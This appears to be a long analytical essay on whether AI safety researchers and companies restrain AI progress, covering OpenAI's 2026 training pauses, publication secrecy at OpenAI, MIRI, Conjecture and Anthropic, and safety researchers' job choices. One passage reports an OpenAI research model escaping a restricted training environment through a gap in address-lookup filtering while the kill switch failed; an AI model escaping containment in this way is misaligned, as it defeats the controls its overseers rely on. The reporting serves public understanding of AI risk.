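OpenAI has stopped some of its work without waiting for anyone else. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August it announced a further slowdown, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had moved resources towards safety. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026), this pause was to last two weeks and applied to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.

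In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave as its two reasons the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had earlier pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls, so in August it was at least partly following its own rule.

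Less than four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was on the market. It was so popular that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). At about the same time, Altman discussed with his staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Former researchers had been issuing warnings and some employees had resigned. A company short of chips also gives up less by pausing, because it can use the chips this frees to serve customers, though Altman did not give this as a reason.

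On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. Before resuming, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI's stricter requirements were slowing releases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

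These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to slow down alone. OpenAI did so repeatedly despite fierce competition. But the August and September pauses were short, and OpenAI was responding to specific failures or warning signs that it had reason to address anyway. Losing two weeks hurts a company much less than giving up the race, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a slowdown lasting months or years.

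### A lawsuit and a proposal for common limits

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a coordinated slowdown could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

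In their suit, the subscribers assume that the leaders' statements reflect a real commitment to hold back. In an assurance game, where each company would slow down only if the others did, companies could say the same things while continuing to race. Whatever its merits, the suit makes it riskier for executives to support a slowdown in public, so a future statement signed by the same people would be somewhat better evidence of what they believe. It also gives a respectable excuse to companies that would rather not coordinate.

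Anthropic has started to publish figures that could help outsiders verify a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. It expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, as Amodei has urged. This comes close to openly declaring a conditional preference, since it implies that Anthropic would work differently if other companies did too.

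In November Pachocki suggested that companies separately adopt "common limits" on how capable their models could become. Each company would cross a limit only after reaching a given milestone in understanding and monitoring what its models do. One of his measures of capability was pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Separate commitments would probably be easier for companies to defend in court than a joint agreement.

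Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signatory of the July statement, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and said he was eager to work on common measures. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it is unaffected by reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep to the limit while still making its models better at the work that the signatories fear automating.

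## Secrecy and publication restraint

Anthropic published its loss figures to make a slowdown easier, but safety researchers who want AI to slow down have more often withheld information that might speed it up.

### How keeping quiet could slow AI

Lena, the hypothetical researcher who stumbled on a faster way to train models, told nobody outside her team. If she had published it, every company could have used it within weeks. Her silence slows the others until one of them makes the same discovery. Suppose her method would speed up the whole field by 5%, and somebody else would find it in eight months. Her silence then delays the field by 5% of eight months, or about 12 days. If nobody else would have found it for ten years, the delay would be six months.

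This assumes that Lena's employer doesn't use the method either. If it does, its own models improve faster while its rivals' don't. A careful company could use that lead to do safety work, but its rivals might also race harder to catch up. The anonymous expert who described closed research as cooperation was presumably thinking of the delay to everyone else. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding a discovery to slow the field or to make money.

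### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

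OpenAI wanted to limit who could initially release a model like GPT-2, and to give researchers time to agree on how to handle the next one. It was not trying to slow AI down. It pointed out that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research, so nobody could control them without slowing the whole field, and it seems to have regarded this as a drawback. Because it published the paper, anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to build a similar model.

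OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model nine months after the first release. The company made each decision itself, after considering how easily each version produced convincing text, how soon others would copy it and what its research partners had found. In a Cornell University study, for example, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that the company could not know about every threat.

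The experiment partly succeeded in starting a norm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists several organisations that held back their own large models that summer, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But this kind of restraint lasts only as long as everyone able to build the model takes part. *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University, which they put online before OpenAI released the original.

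Commentators argued mainly about misuse. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release, though its author did not claim to know the right answer.

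OpenAI stopped using this kind of staged release for its flagship models. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 without ever releasing the model itself, and it has done the same with most of its leading models since. The company still limits who gets a model and when, but it now has a commercial reason to do so.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In November 2018, a few months before GPT-2, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gone much further. It announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) described this as the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

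MIRI's researchers were looking for basic concepts for thinking clearly about alignment. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) used two mathematical examples to explain why such concepts might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more trustworthy but can't make a computer faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it helped researchers invent the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its discoveries would resemble, and finding out might take years, so it preferred to wait before publishing.

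The argument is stronger if AGI is far off. If existing methods were close to producing it, a new theory would have little time to affect capabilities. Many people at MIRI thought AGI might well be close, but the institute did not want a policy that was safe only if they were right.

MIRI kept research private only partly for fear of helping capabilities research. It also thought that its half-finished ideas were of little use to anyone else and that explaining them took time away from coming up with better ones. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI therefore expected secrecy to speed up its own research, and some of these reasons would have applied even if its work could never have made AI more capable.

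By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their main project, a secret effort to find a basis for alignable AI that didn't rely on today's machine-learning methods. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) records that the project had "largely failed" and that most of the institute's other research was still nondisclosed by default.

In 2023 MIRI began putting policy and public communication ahead of research, as *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* explains. It can't persuade governments to agree to a halt if it works in secret. In April and May 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published work on catching covert training runs during a pause and stopping information from leaking out of untrusted data centres. If the 2018 rule still applies to some of MIRI's technical research, it covers a much smaller part of the institute's work than it once did.

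### Conjecture

Conjecture, an alignment start-up, wrote down in detail how to keep a secret. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, and sorts it into three levels:

- Secret information is for named individuals, whom staff must list in writing.
- Private information is for a looser group, such as the company or part of the alignment community.
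- Public information is for anyone.

At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as a secret. Employees could not even reveal that the company was interested in using a published technique to train models faster, because this might draw attention to the technique. If asked, employees were to admit they were keeping secrets and explain why.

Connor Leahy, who ran the company, had access to every secret. Making a secret project private required the agreement of Leahy and everyone working on it. Publishing private work required the agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one nervous colleague could keep a harmless result secret indefinitely.

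Secrets are hard to keep in a company of any size. If 30 employees know a secret and each has a 95% chance of never leaking it, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If only five know it, the chance is about 77%. Conjecture therefore told staff to share secrets only with people who needed to know, and preferably out loud rather than in writing.

Conjecture's policy is unusually direct evidence of a norm against speeding up capabilities, because it both sets an expectation and penalizes people who violate it. Anyone who leaked on purpose would be dismissed, however senior. Conjecture also described a leak as a serious breach of trust in "the alignment community as a whole", so it evidently expected people elsewhere to disapprove. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, gave feedback on the policy, though they didn't necessarily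 agree with it. Employees also had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and some may have kept quiet because they feared losing their jobs, not because they accepted the norm.

Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, and it is still on the company's website. Leahy, however, left the top job in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the remaining staff still follow the policy, because a secrecy policy leaves few visible traces when it works.

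### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divides the company's research into three kinds and states a publication rule that depends on which kind a project belongs to.

| Kind of research | Example | Anthropic's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making language models more efficient | Generally doesn't publish |
| Alignment capabilities | Training a model on human feedback | Has published much of it |
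| Alignment science | Studying what happens inside a model | Has published much of it |

Anthropic explained the first row by saying that it did not wish "to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Few companies have endorsed the norm so explicitly. But training on human feedback goes in the second row, even though Anthropic acknowledged that such methods are often economically valuable. The rule therefore covers pure capabilities research but not the kind of spillover that Habryka and Christiano argued about.

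Anthropic also held back its chatbot, Claude, after training the first version in the spring of 2022. It decided to use Claude for safety research, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front on capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter thought Claude had been better than any public system when it came out, and worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating AI by competing.

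Anthropic's statement on publication is still on its website, and the company still does not publish many details of how it trains its models. Its restraint over products did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic said Claude 3 Opus outperformed its competitors on most common tests, and it has since become one of the companies with the most capable models. Advertising the best model puts pressure on rivals even if the company never explains how it built the model.

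### Should safety researchers publish what they learn about models?

Rules like Anthropic's are hardest to apply to interpretability research, because work that might reveal whether a model is deceiving people might also help developers build more capable models.

Nate Soares supported interpretability research, but in April 2023 he argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep it closed once it could substantially advance capabilities. Later that month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* and concluded that the answer depends on the project. They proposed that researchers publish their work widely unless it has high potential to advance capabilities, in which case they should first show it to a few trusted people and organisations.

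The best-known example of harm begins with Anthropic's discovery of "induction heads", which its researchers described in 2022. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever came after it. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a story and the model later reads "Harry", an induction head predicts "Potter". The researchers thought this simple mechanism might explain much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

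A team centred at Stanford was then trying to replace attention, the mechanism most language models use to draw on earlier text, with something that needed less computation on long documents. The team's existing alternatives were poor at language, and they failed when tested on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads. The team then designed a new component that passed. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* reported that a small model combining this component with two layers of attention predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size. A follow-up design, Hyena, matched a standard model on passages of moderate length while using 20% less computation in training.

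So interpretability research did help someone design a more efficient model. The design needed 20% less computation, which means getting 1.25 times as much from each chip. If the field were becoming three times as efficient every year, it would make that much progress in ln(1.25)/ln(3) = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The design would have accelerated AI by that much if every company had adopted it, the savings had held up in the largest models and nobody would have found them otherwise.

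Even then, interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The team also used a test in which a model has to recall an item after seeing its partner, and researchers had been giving neural networks such tests since at least 2014. The team might well have noticed the weakness without knowing about induction heads. If the discovery of induction heads contributed a tenth of the gain, its share would be about a week. If frontier companies ignored the design, its share would be close to zero.

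The example therefore shows that spillover from interpretability happens, but it is poor evidence that the spillover has been large. Soares worried mainly about what would happen if the research succeeded, so a small effect in 2023 doesn't refute him, though it does weaken the case for hiding ordinary results. Secrecy would have made it harder for early interpretability research to get the recruits and outside scrutiny it needed.

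### What secrecy costs

MIRI predicted many of the drawbacks of its policy. It expected more trouble recruiting and judging new researchers, less useful feedback from people elsewhere, and more difficulty raising money, since donors would not know whether the work was worth supporting. It also expected other researchers to lose the benefit of its ideas, but was less worried about this.

Donors mostly kept funding the institute, although few outsiders could assess its research. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from others, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. When the main project failed, Soares was unsure whether the cause was mistakes by the researchers, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. If a failed project has been published, outsiders can help to work out why it failed, and others who have the same idea can avoid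 repeating it.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, wrote in a 2021 LessWrong essay that researchers there were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also felt pressure not to talk openly about AI, even in general terms.

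MIRI reported that secrecy freed its researchers to think, whereas Taylor found it isolating. Both could be true, because private discussions give the people included someone to talk to while cutting off those left out. Much of the long discussion that followed Taylor's essay was about her wider experiences, which some commenters blamed mainly on people outside MIRI. The essay is therefore better evidence of what the secrecy rules were than of how much harm they did.

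Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate. A group that says it has ideas too dangerous to share may have dangerous ideas, mediocre ones or none, and outsiders tend to judge the claim by what they already think of the group. The same is true of a company that says it is withholding capabilities research for everyone's benefit.

Some people in the field think secrecy is futile. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that a secret is stable only if nobody knows it, one person knows it or everybody does, and that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone understands how it works. It describes this view as "wildly divergent" from what the larger alignment community accepts. That is one person's guess about a community that has misjudged itself before, but it suggests that at least some members think secrecy is the accepted view.

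### Telling caution from commercial interest

A company will hide a cheaper way to train models whether it worries about the pace of AI or about its market share, so we can infer almost nothing about its motive from that secrecy. We can infer more when an organisation withholds something it could not have sold, or loses money by withholding it.

How a company treats safety research can also suggest why it keeps secrets. A cautious company would hide capabilities results but share evidence of danger, even if it was embarrassing, while a company protecting its business would be tempted to hide both.

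Google DeepMind appears to withhold some research for commercial reasons, judging by the most detailed report on its practices. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher said it had blocked work that made Gemini, its language model, look less capable or less safe than its rivals. The company also reportedly withheld a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared seeming hostile to OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

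A six-month delay slows everyone outside Google DeepMind a little, whatever the reason for it. But the people who described the delay attributed it to competition, and the norm would require a company to publish a paper that makes its own model look unsafe rather than block it.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Either reason alone would explain the decision. The table applies the test to all these cases.

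| Case | Commercial effect of holding back | Most likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Small, since OpenAI had no product to sell | Caution about misuse |
| MIRI's research, from 2018 | None to protect, and fundraising became harder | Caution about capabilities, plus a wish to work undisturbed |
| Conjecture's projects, from 2022 | Protected any valuable methods | Unclear, though the written reason was caution |
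| Anthropic's capabilities research | Protects valuable methods | Unclear |
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022 | Probably lost early customers | Caution about pace |
| GPT-4's training details, 2023 | Protected valuable methods | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind's papers, 2025 | Protected valuable methods and its reputation | Mostly commercial |

Only the cases of MIRI and the first Claude provide much evidence of a norm against speeding AI up, and even the delay in releasing Claude could have other explanations. Anthropic was about a year old when it trained the model and may not have been ready to run a public service. It also described the decision only afterwards, when it had a reputation for caution to maintain. Still, ChatGPT became famous during the delay, so Anthropic may have given up a great deal by waiting.

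Anthropic delayed Claude's release while it was well ahead of what the public could use, and ended the delay when others had nearly caught up. Tom, who refuses capabilities work only as long as his colleagues do, would behave the same way.

Conjecture's case is less clear because a start-up with investors has good reasons to guard its methods. But Conjecture's staff could not mention even an interest in some published techniques. Caution explains that rule more easily than commercial secrecy does, because most start-ups like to advertise that they are using the latest techniques.

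### What companies withhold in 2026

The clearest recent case of restraint concerns weaknesses in encryption, not the pace of AI. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and that they were working with the government. Just before this, Anthropic had published four papers on a newer kind of cryptography, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

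Publishing the weaknesses would have brought the companies a lot of attention, so they probably gave something up by withholding them. But they were following a decades-old practice in computer security of warning those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. The victims of a security flaw are obvious, and secrecy is needed only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Someone who withholds a better training method can't point to a particular victim or say when it will be safe to publish.

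People who favour an AI slowdown now often want companies to reveal more about themselves, so that others can verify that they are slowing down. Publishing Anthropic's loss figures may hurt the company slightly in business, because they could help rivals judge how well its training works. But the figures don't show how to train a better model.

A company can publish how capable its models are and keep its methods secret, so the two policies are compatible. Most of the senior people in Ajeya Cotra's poll had already accepted something similar when they backed her plan to measure what language models can do. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can also cite the danger of helping its rivals. Outsiders should be suspicious if it gives this reason for withholding test results as readily as for withholding training methods.

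### Machine learning researchers at large

Secrecy goes against the habits of most machine-learning researchers, who usually post their papers online for free before peer review. In 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the survey, which asked each respondent how openly researchers should share three aspects of research, chosen at random from six. The possible answers ranged from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time" and included needing a very strong reason not to share.

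Most respondents thought researchers must always share their results and at least a general description of their methods. Far fewer said the same about code, training data or trained models. OpenAI met this standard with GPT-2, and its handling of the model was fairly ordinary, because it published the paper and withheld things that many respondents thought optional. MIRI and Conjecture did not meet the standard, because they withheld the ideas themselves.

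A clear majority also agreed that institutions should review machine-learning research for potential harms before publishing it, as did nearly all the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed. Support for review therefore does little to distinguish safety researchers from their colleagues. A reviewer might be looking for privacy violations or information that could help terrorists, and could readily approve a paper that halves the cost of training.

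Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether researchers should withhold a result because it would speed up AI progress. Many respondents might have found the question strange, since most machine-learning papers aim to speed up progress. A safety researcher at a university who withholds such a result has no product to protect, gives up a publication that would have helped their career and gets no credit for withholding it. A few dozen documented cases would be better evidence for a norm of withholding such results than any company's policy, but the people involved have strong reasons not to document them.

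## Where safety researchers go to work

Researchers' careers should be one of the easier places to look for a norm against speeding up AI. People who join a frontier company tend to list the job on LinkedIn, whereas withholding a discovery usually leaves no trace. Such a norm could take at least three forms.

| Form | What it asks of people | What we should see if they follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Don't work for a frontier company | Few safety researchers at the companies, and criticism of those who join |
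| Middle | Work there only in a safety role | Many people on safety teams, and hardly any training larger models |
| Weak | Take any role if you gain enough skill or influence | Some people in capabilities roles early on, who later move to safety |

Lena follows the middle form. She turned down a job making training cheaper and joined a frontier company's safety team. The weak form is hard to test because nearly every job at a frontier company teaches people something, so nearly everyone who takes one can say they are complying.

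A few people publicly defend the strict form. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a complaint to 80,000 Hours about listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer argued that OpenAI had drawn Google and others into a race, that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way, and that AI safety advisers should not support such companies by default.

### What graduates of safety programmes do next

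MATS is a large fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This would be surprising if most of the field followed the strict form.

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities. Respondents on company safety teams generally put themselves in the alignment group, but MATS did not say how many there were, so the survey can't test the strict form.

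The 72 alumni who replied were 46% of about 157, and those who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to reply. Two more alumni reported doing capabilities work, but too late for MATS to count them. Including them would make the share 3 of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS thinks this figure is misleading because it leaves out others who also replied late. If the remaining 83 alumni were five times as likely to be doing capabilities work, at about 20%, they would add 17 people, bringing the total to 20 of 157, or 13%.

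The label is also uncertain. Two of the three worked at Anthropic, at least one of them on its pretraining team. MATS says the third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety.

Later figures suggest that the share of MATS alumni working on capabilities is well above 1.4%. MATS has since reported eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. By early 2026, 446 people had taken part in the program, and MATS reported that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If the ratio and the 80% figure describe the same group, about 10% of alumni, or around 45 people, work on capabilities. The share would be lower if the ratio leaves out people who do safety research without an employer.

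A separate search through the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, produced a rough estimate that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may have worked in policy or operations, and the estimate leaves out alumni who do capabilities work elsewhere. Several of the fellowships also train people for policy careers, and their alumni are less likely to get offers to build models.

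The newest MATS survey has no usable figure for how many alumni work at frontier companies. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and MATS published a table covering 106 of them. The column for frontier companies averages 81% across the cohorts and the column for AI safety organisations averages 95%, so at least three-quarters of respondents must be counted in both. MATS does not define either column, and its summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations than the table. MATS also warns that the survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

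In the usable figures, alumni in safety roles greatly outnumber those in capabilities roles, which fits the middle form fairly well. But most people who spend months training for safety research would go on to do it even if nobody disapproved of capabilities work. Data on how many alumni turned down capabilities jobs, and why, would be more informative.

MATS does not seem very worried about alumni who go into capabilities work. The person who reported the eight-to-one ratio guessed that a programme could break even if it produced 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. An example with invented numbers shows why someone might think so. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, AGI is ten years away, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. If progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, it becomes 5% faster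 and AGI arrives after about 9.5 years. By then, the 1,500 safety researchers have done about 14,300 person-years of work, compared with the 10,000 that the original 1,000 would have done in ten years.

A programme could therefore lose half its graduates to capabilities work and still do good, as long as safety researchers can divide up the work. But extra researchers would do little to speed up the four slow problems in Soares's example.

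### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) has become stricter since it first appeared. 80,000 Hours originally thought that speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, but that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It told people early in their careers that what they learned would generally matter more than the direct effects of their work. This position is close to the weak form of the norm, with exceptions for work such as fundraising or making very large models cheaper to train.

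80,000 Hours began revising the article in May 2024. In introducing the new version, Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about people working for frontier companies. The revised article says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It recommends avoiding all of those jobs, including sales, human resources and operations, unless the reader trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

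80,000 Hours' new rule of thumb is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards such AI. It calls this rule "pretty reasonable" but not always decisive, and still thinks a frontier company is the best place for some of its readers to work. So its advice has moved most of the way from the weak form to the middle one.

The revised article also rejects the common excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. And if talent is scarce, an extra applicant increases the total work done.

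Zvi Mowshowitz had objected to the earlier advice in an interview on 80,000 Hours' own podcast. He thought it reasonable to join a company's safety team after checking that the team does real safety work, but indefensible for anyone who shares his view of the risks to help build frontier models in order to gain skills or influence. "Do not be one of those people," he said, adding that there are plenty of other places to learn about AI.

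Mowshowitz and the anonymous expert who favoured such jobs disagree partly about how many people are driving progress. The expert counted the 6,000 authors at a conference, whereas Mowshowitz thought that only hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were advancing AI in the dangerous ways. If there are 500 of them, one more person makes 12 times as much difference as if there are 6,000, and would need to expect 12 times the benefit before taking the job.

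### Should a safety organisation advertise jobs at OpenAI?

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which listed some posts at OpenAI. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, argued that it should stop. Raemon, a forum user, gave these main reasons:

- OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI, 20% of the computing power it had at the time. It provided nowhere near that much and later disbanded the team.
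- It had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and not to reveal that the agreements existed.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, had described its chief executive, Sam Altman, as less than honest with the board.
- Several former employees thought its safety culture was not on track to handle AGI.

Raemon accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI if they understood the company well and had a plan, but thought a job board was a poor way to find them. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though he considered that case less clear.

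Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. After the news about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to keep rivals from stealing its models, and that the world is safer if it succeeds. He expected the safety jobs to be valuable even if the people doing them had less power than their colleagues in capabilities.

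This reply clearly states the middle form, and much of the discussion that followed was about whether outsiders can apply it. One commenter on Raemon's post had heard that OpenAI safety staff came under heavy pressure to make their work useful for products. Another would have been shocked if the company had pushed people hired for alignment research into capabilities work against their will. A third gave about a 55% chance that an OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with existential safety, and a 25% chance that it did more good than harm.

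If that third participant is right, many people who sincerely try to follow the middle form break it by accident when they take a job because its title includes "safety" and end up improving the product.

The dispute shows that safety researchers will try to withhold help from a company, since Raemon's post received a score of 266 on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is weaker evidence of a norm about how fast companies should move. Raemon argued mainly from OpenAI's broken promises and secrecy, and mentioned its contribution to the AI race only as a further, more open-ended argument. If OpenAI had kept its promises and moved just as fast, he would have found it much harder to persuade people.

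### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems seeking power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he said he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave.

He was joining despite still being worried. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's whole future. He also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that there was a serious chance Anthropic itself would play an important part in human extinction.

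Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic probably shortens timelines and intensifies the race. But he thought this harm was smaller than the good a careful frontier company can do, for instance by setting an example in testing for danger or supporting regulation. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he did not think his decision to work there depended on it, because he thought someone could be right to work at a harmful company if their own work there did enough good.

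Some people in the field believe that everyone should concentrate on restraining AI development from outside the companies. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but did not want to rely on it alone, because somebody would still have to do the safety research that a pause allows time for. He also worried that Anthropic already employed too many of the field's best people, and admitted that he was making this worse.

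So Carlsmith treats speeding up AI as a harm that other benefits can outweigh, as Cotra did when she funded tests that she expected to shorten timelines. Still, he wrote several thousand words defending his change of job. People rarely do that unless they expect colleagues to disapprove, so his post is some evidence of a normative expectation.

Much of the criticism Carlsmith received was about his financial stake in Anthropic. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why he was taking shares in the company, since he might lose a fortune if he concluded that Claude was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider later.

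Another reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. He answered that he supported the right kind of global ban but had not yet worked out how much public support should be required to lift it. A third reader wanted Anthropic employees who share Carlsmith's fears to press the company to voice them to policymakers. These readers were asking him to be independent and outspoken at Anthropic, which makes sense only if they could tolerate his working there.

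### People who left

Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours connects their departure to disagreements about safety. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned, citing a lack of support. Jan Leike, who had led the team, now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic.

Those who moved to Anthropic left one frontier company for another, which the strict form rules out. The middle form allows the move for someone like Leike, but not for founders who go on to train frontier models. The people who resigned in 2024 complained mainly that OpenAI gave safety too little priority. That is hard to separate from how fast it developed its models, because a company that gives its safety team less computing power than it promised has more left for building the next model.

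Others may have left because of the pace of AI development without saying so. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to stop former employees from criticising it. People who refuse to join are even harder to find, because few of them say so publicly. The strict form is therefore probably more popular than it appears from the public record.

### Why jobs are weak evidence of beliefs

Someone who strongly opposes speeding up AI may still have good reasons to work at a frontier company, such as pay. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. People in this group also have motives other than money, since 30% of early MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, but it is easier to go without pay for a few months than for a whole career.

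Companies also offer access to the most capable models, more computing power and experienced colleagues. How much access to the models matters depends on the research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that researchers outside the companies do excellent interpretability work on slightly weaker models. He thought that research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors needs the most capable models more. If this access draws researchers to the companies, those who study supervision should join more often than those who study interpretability.

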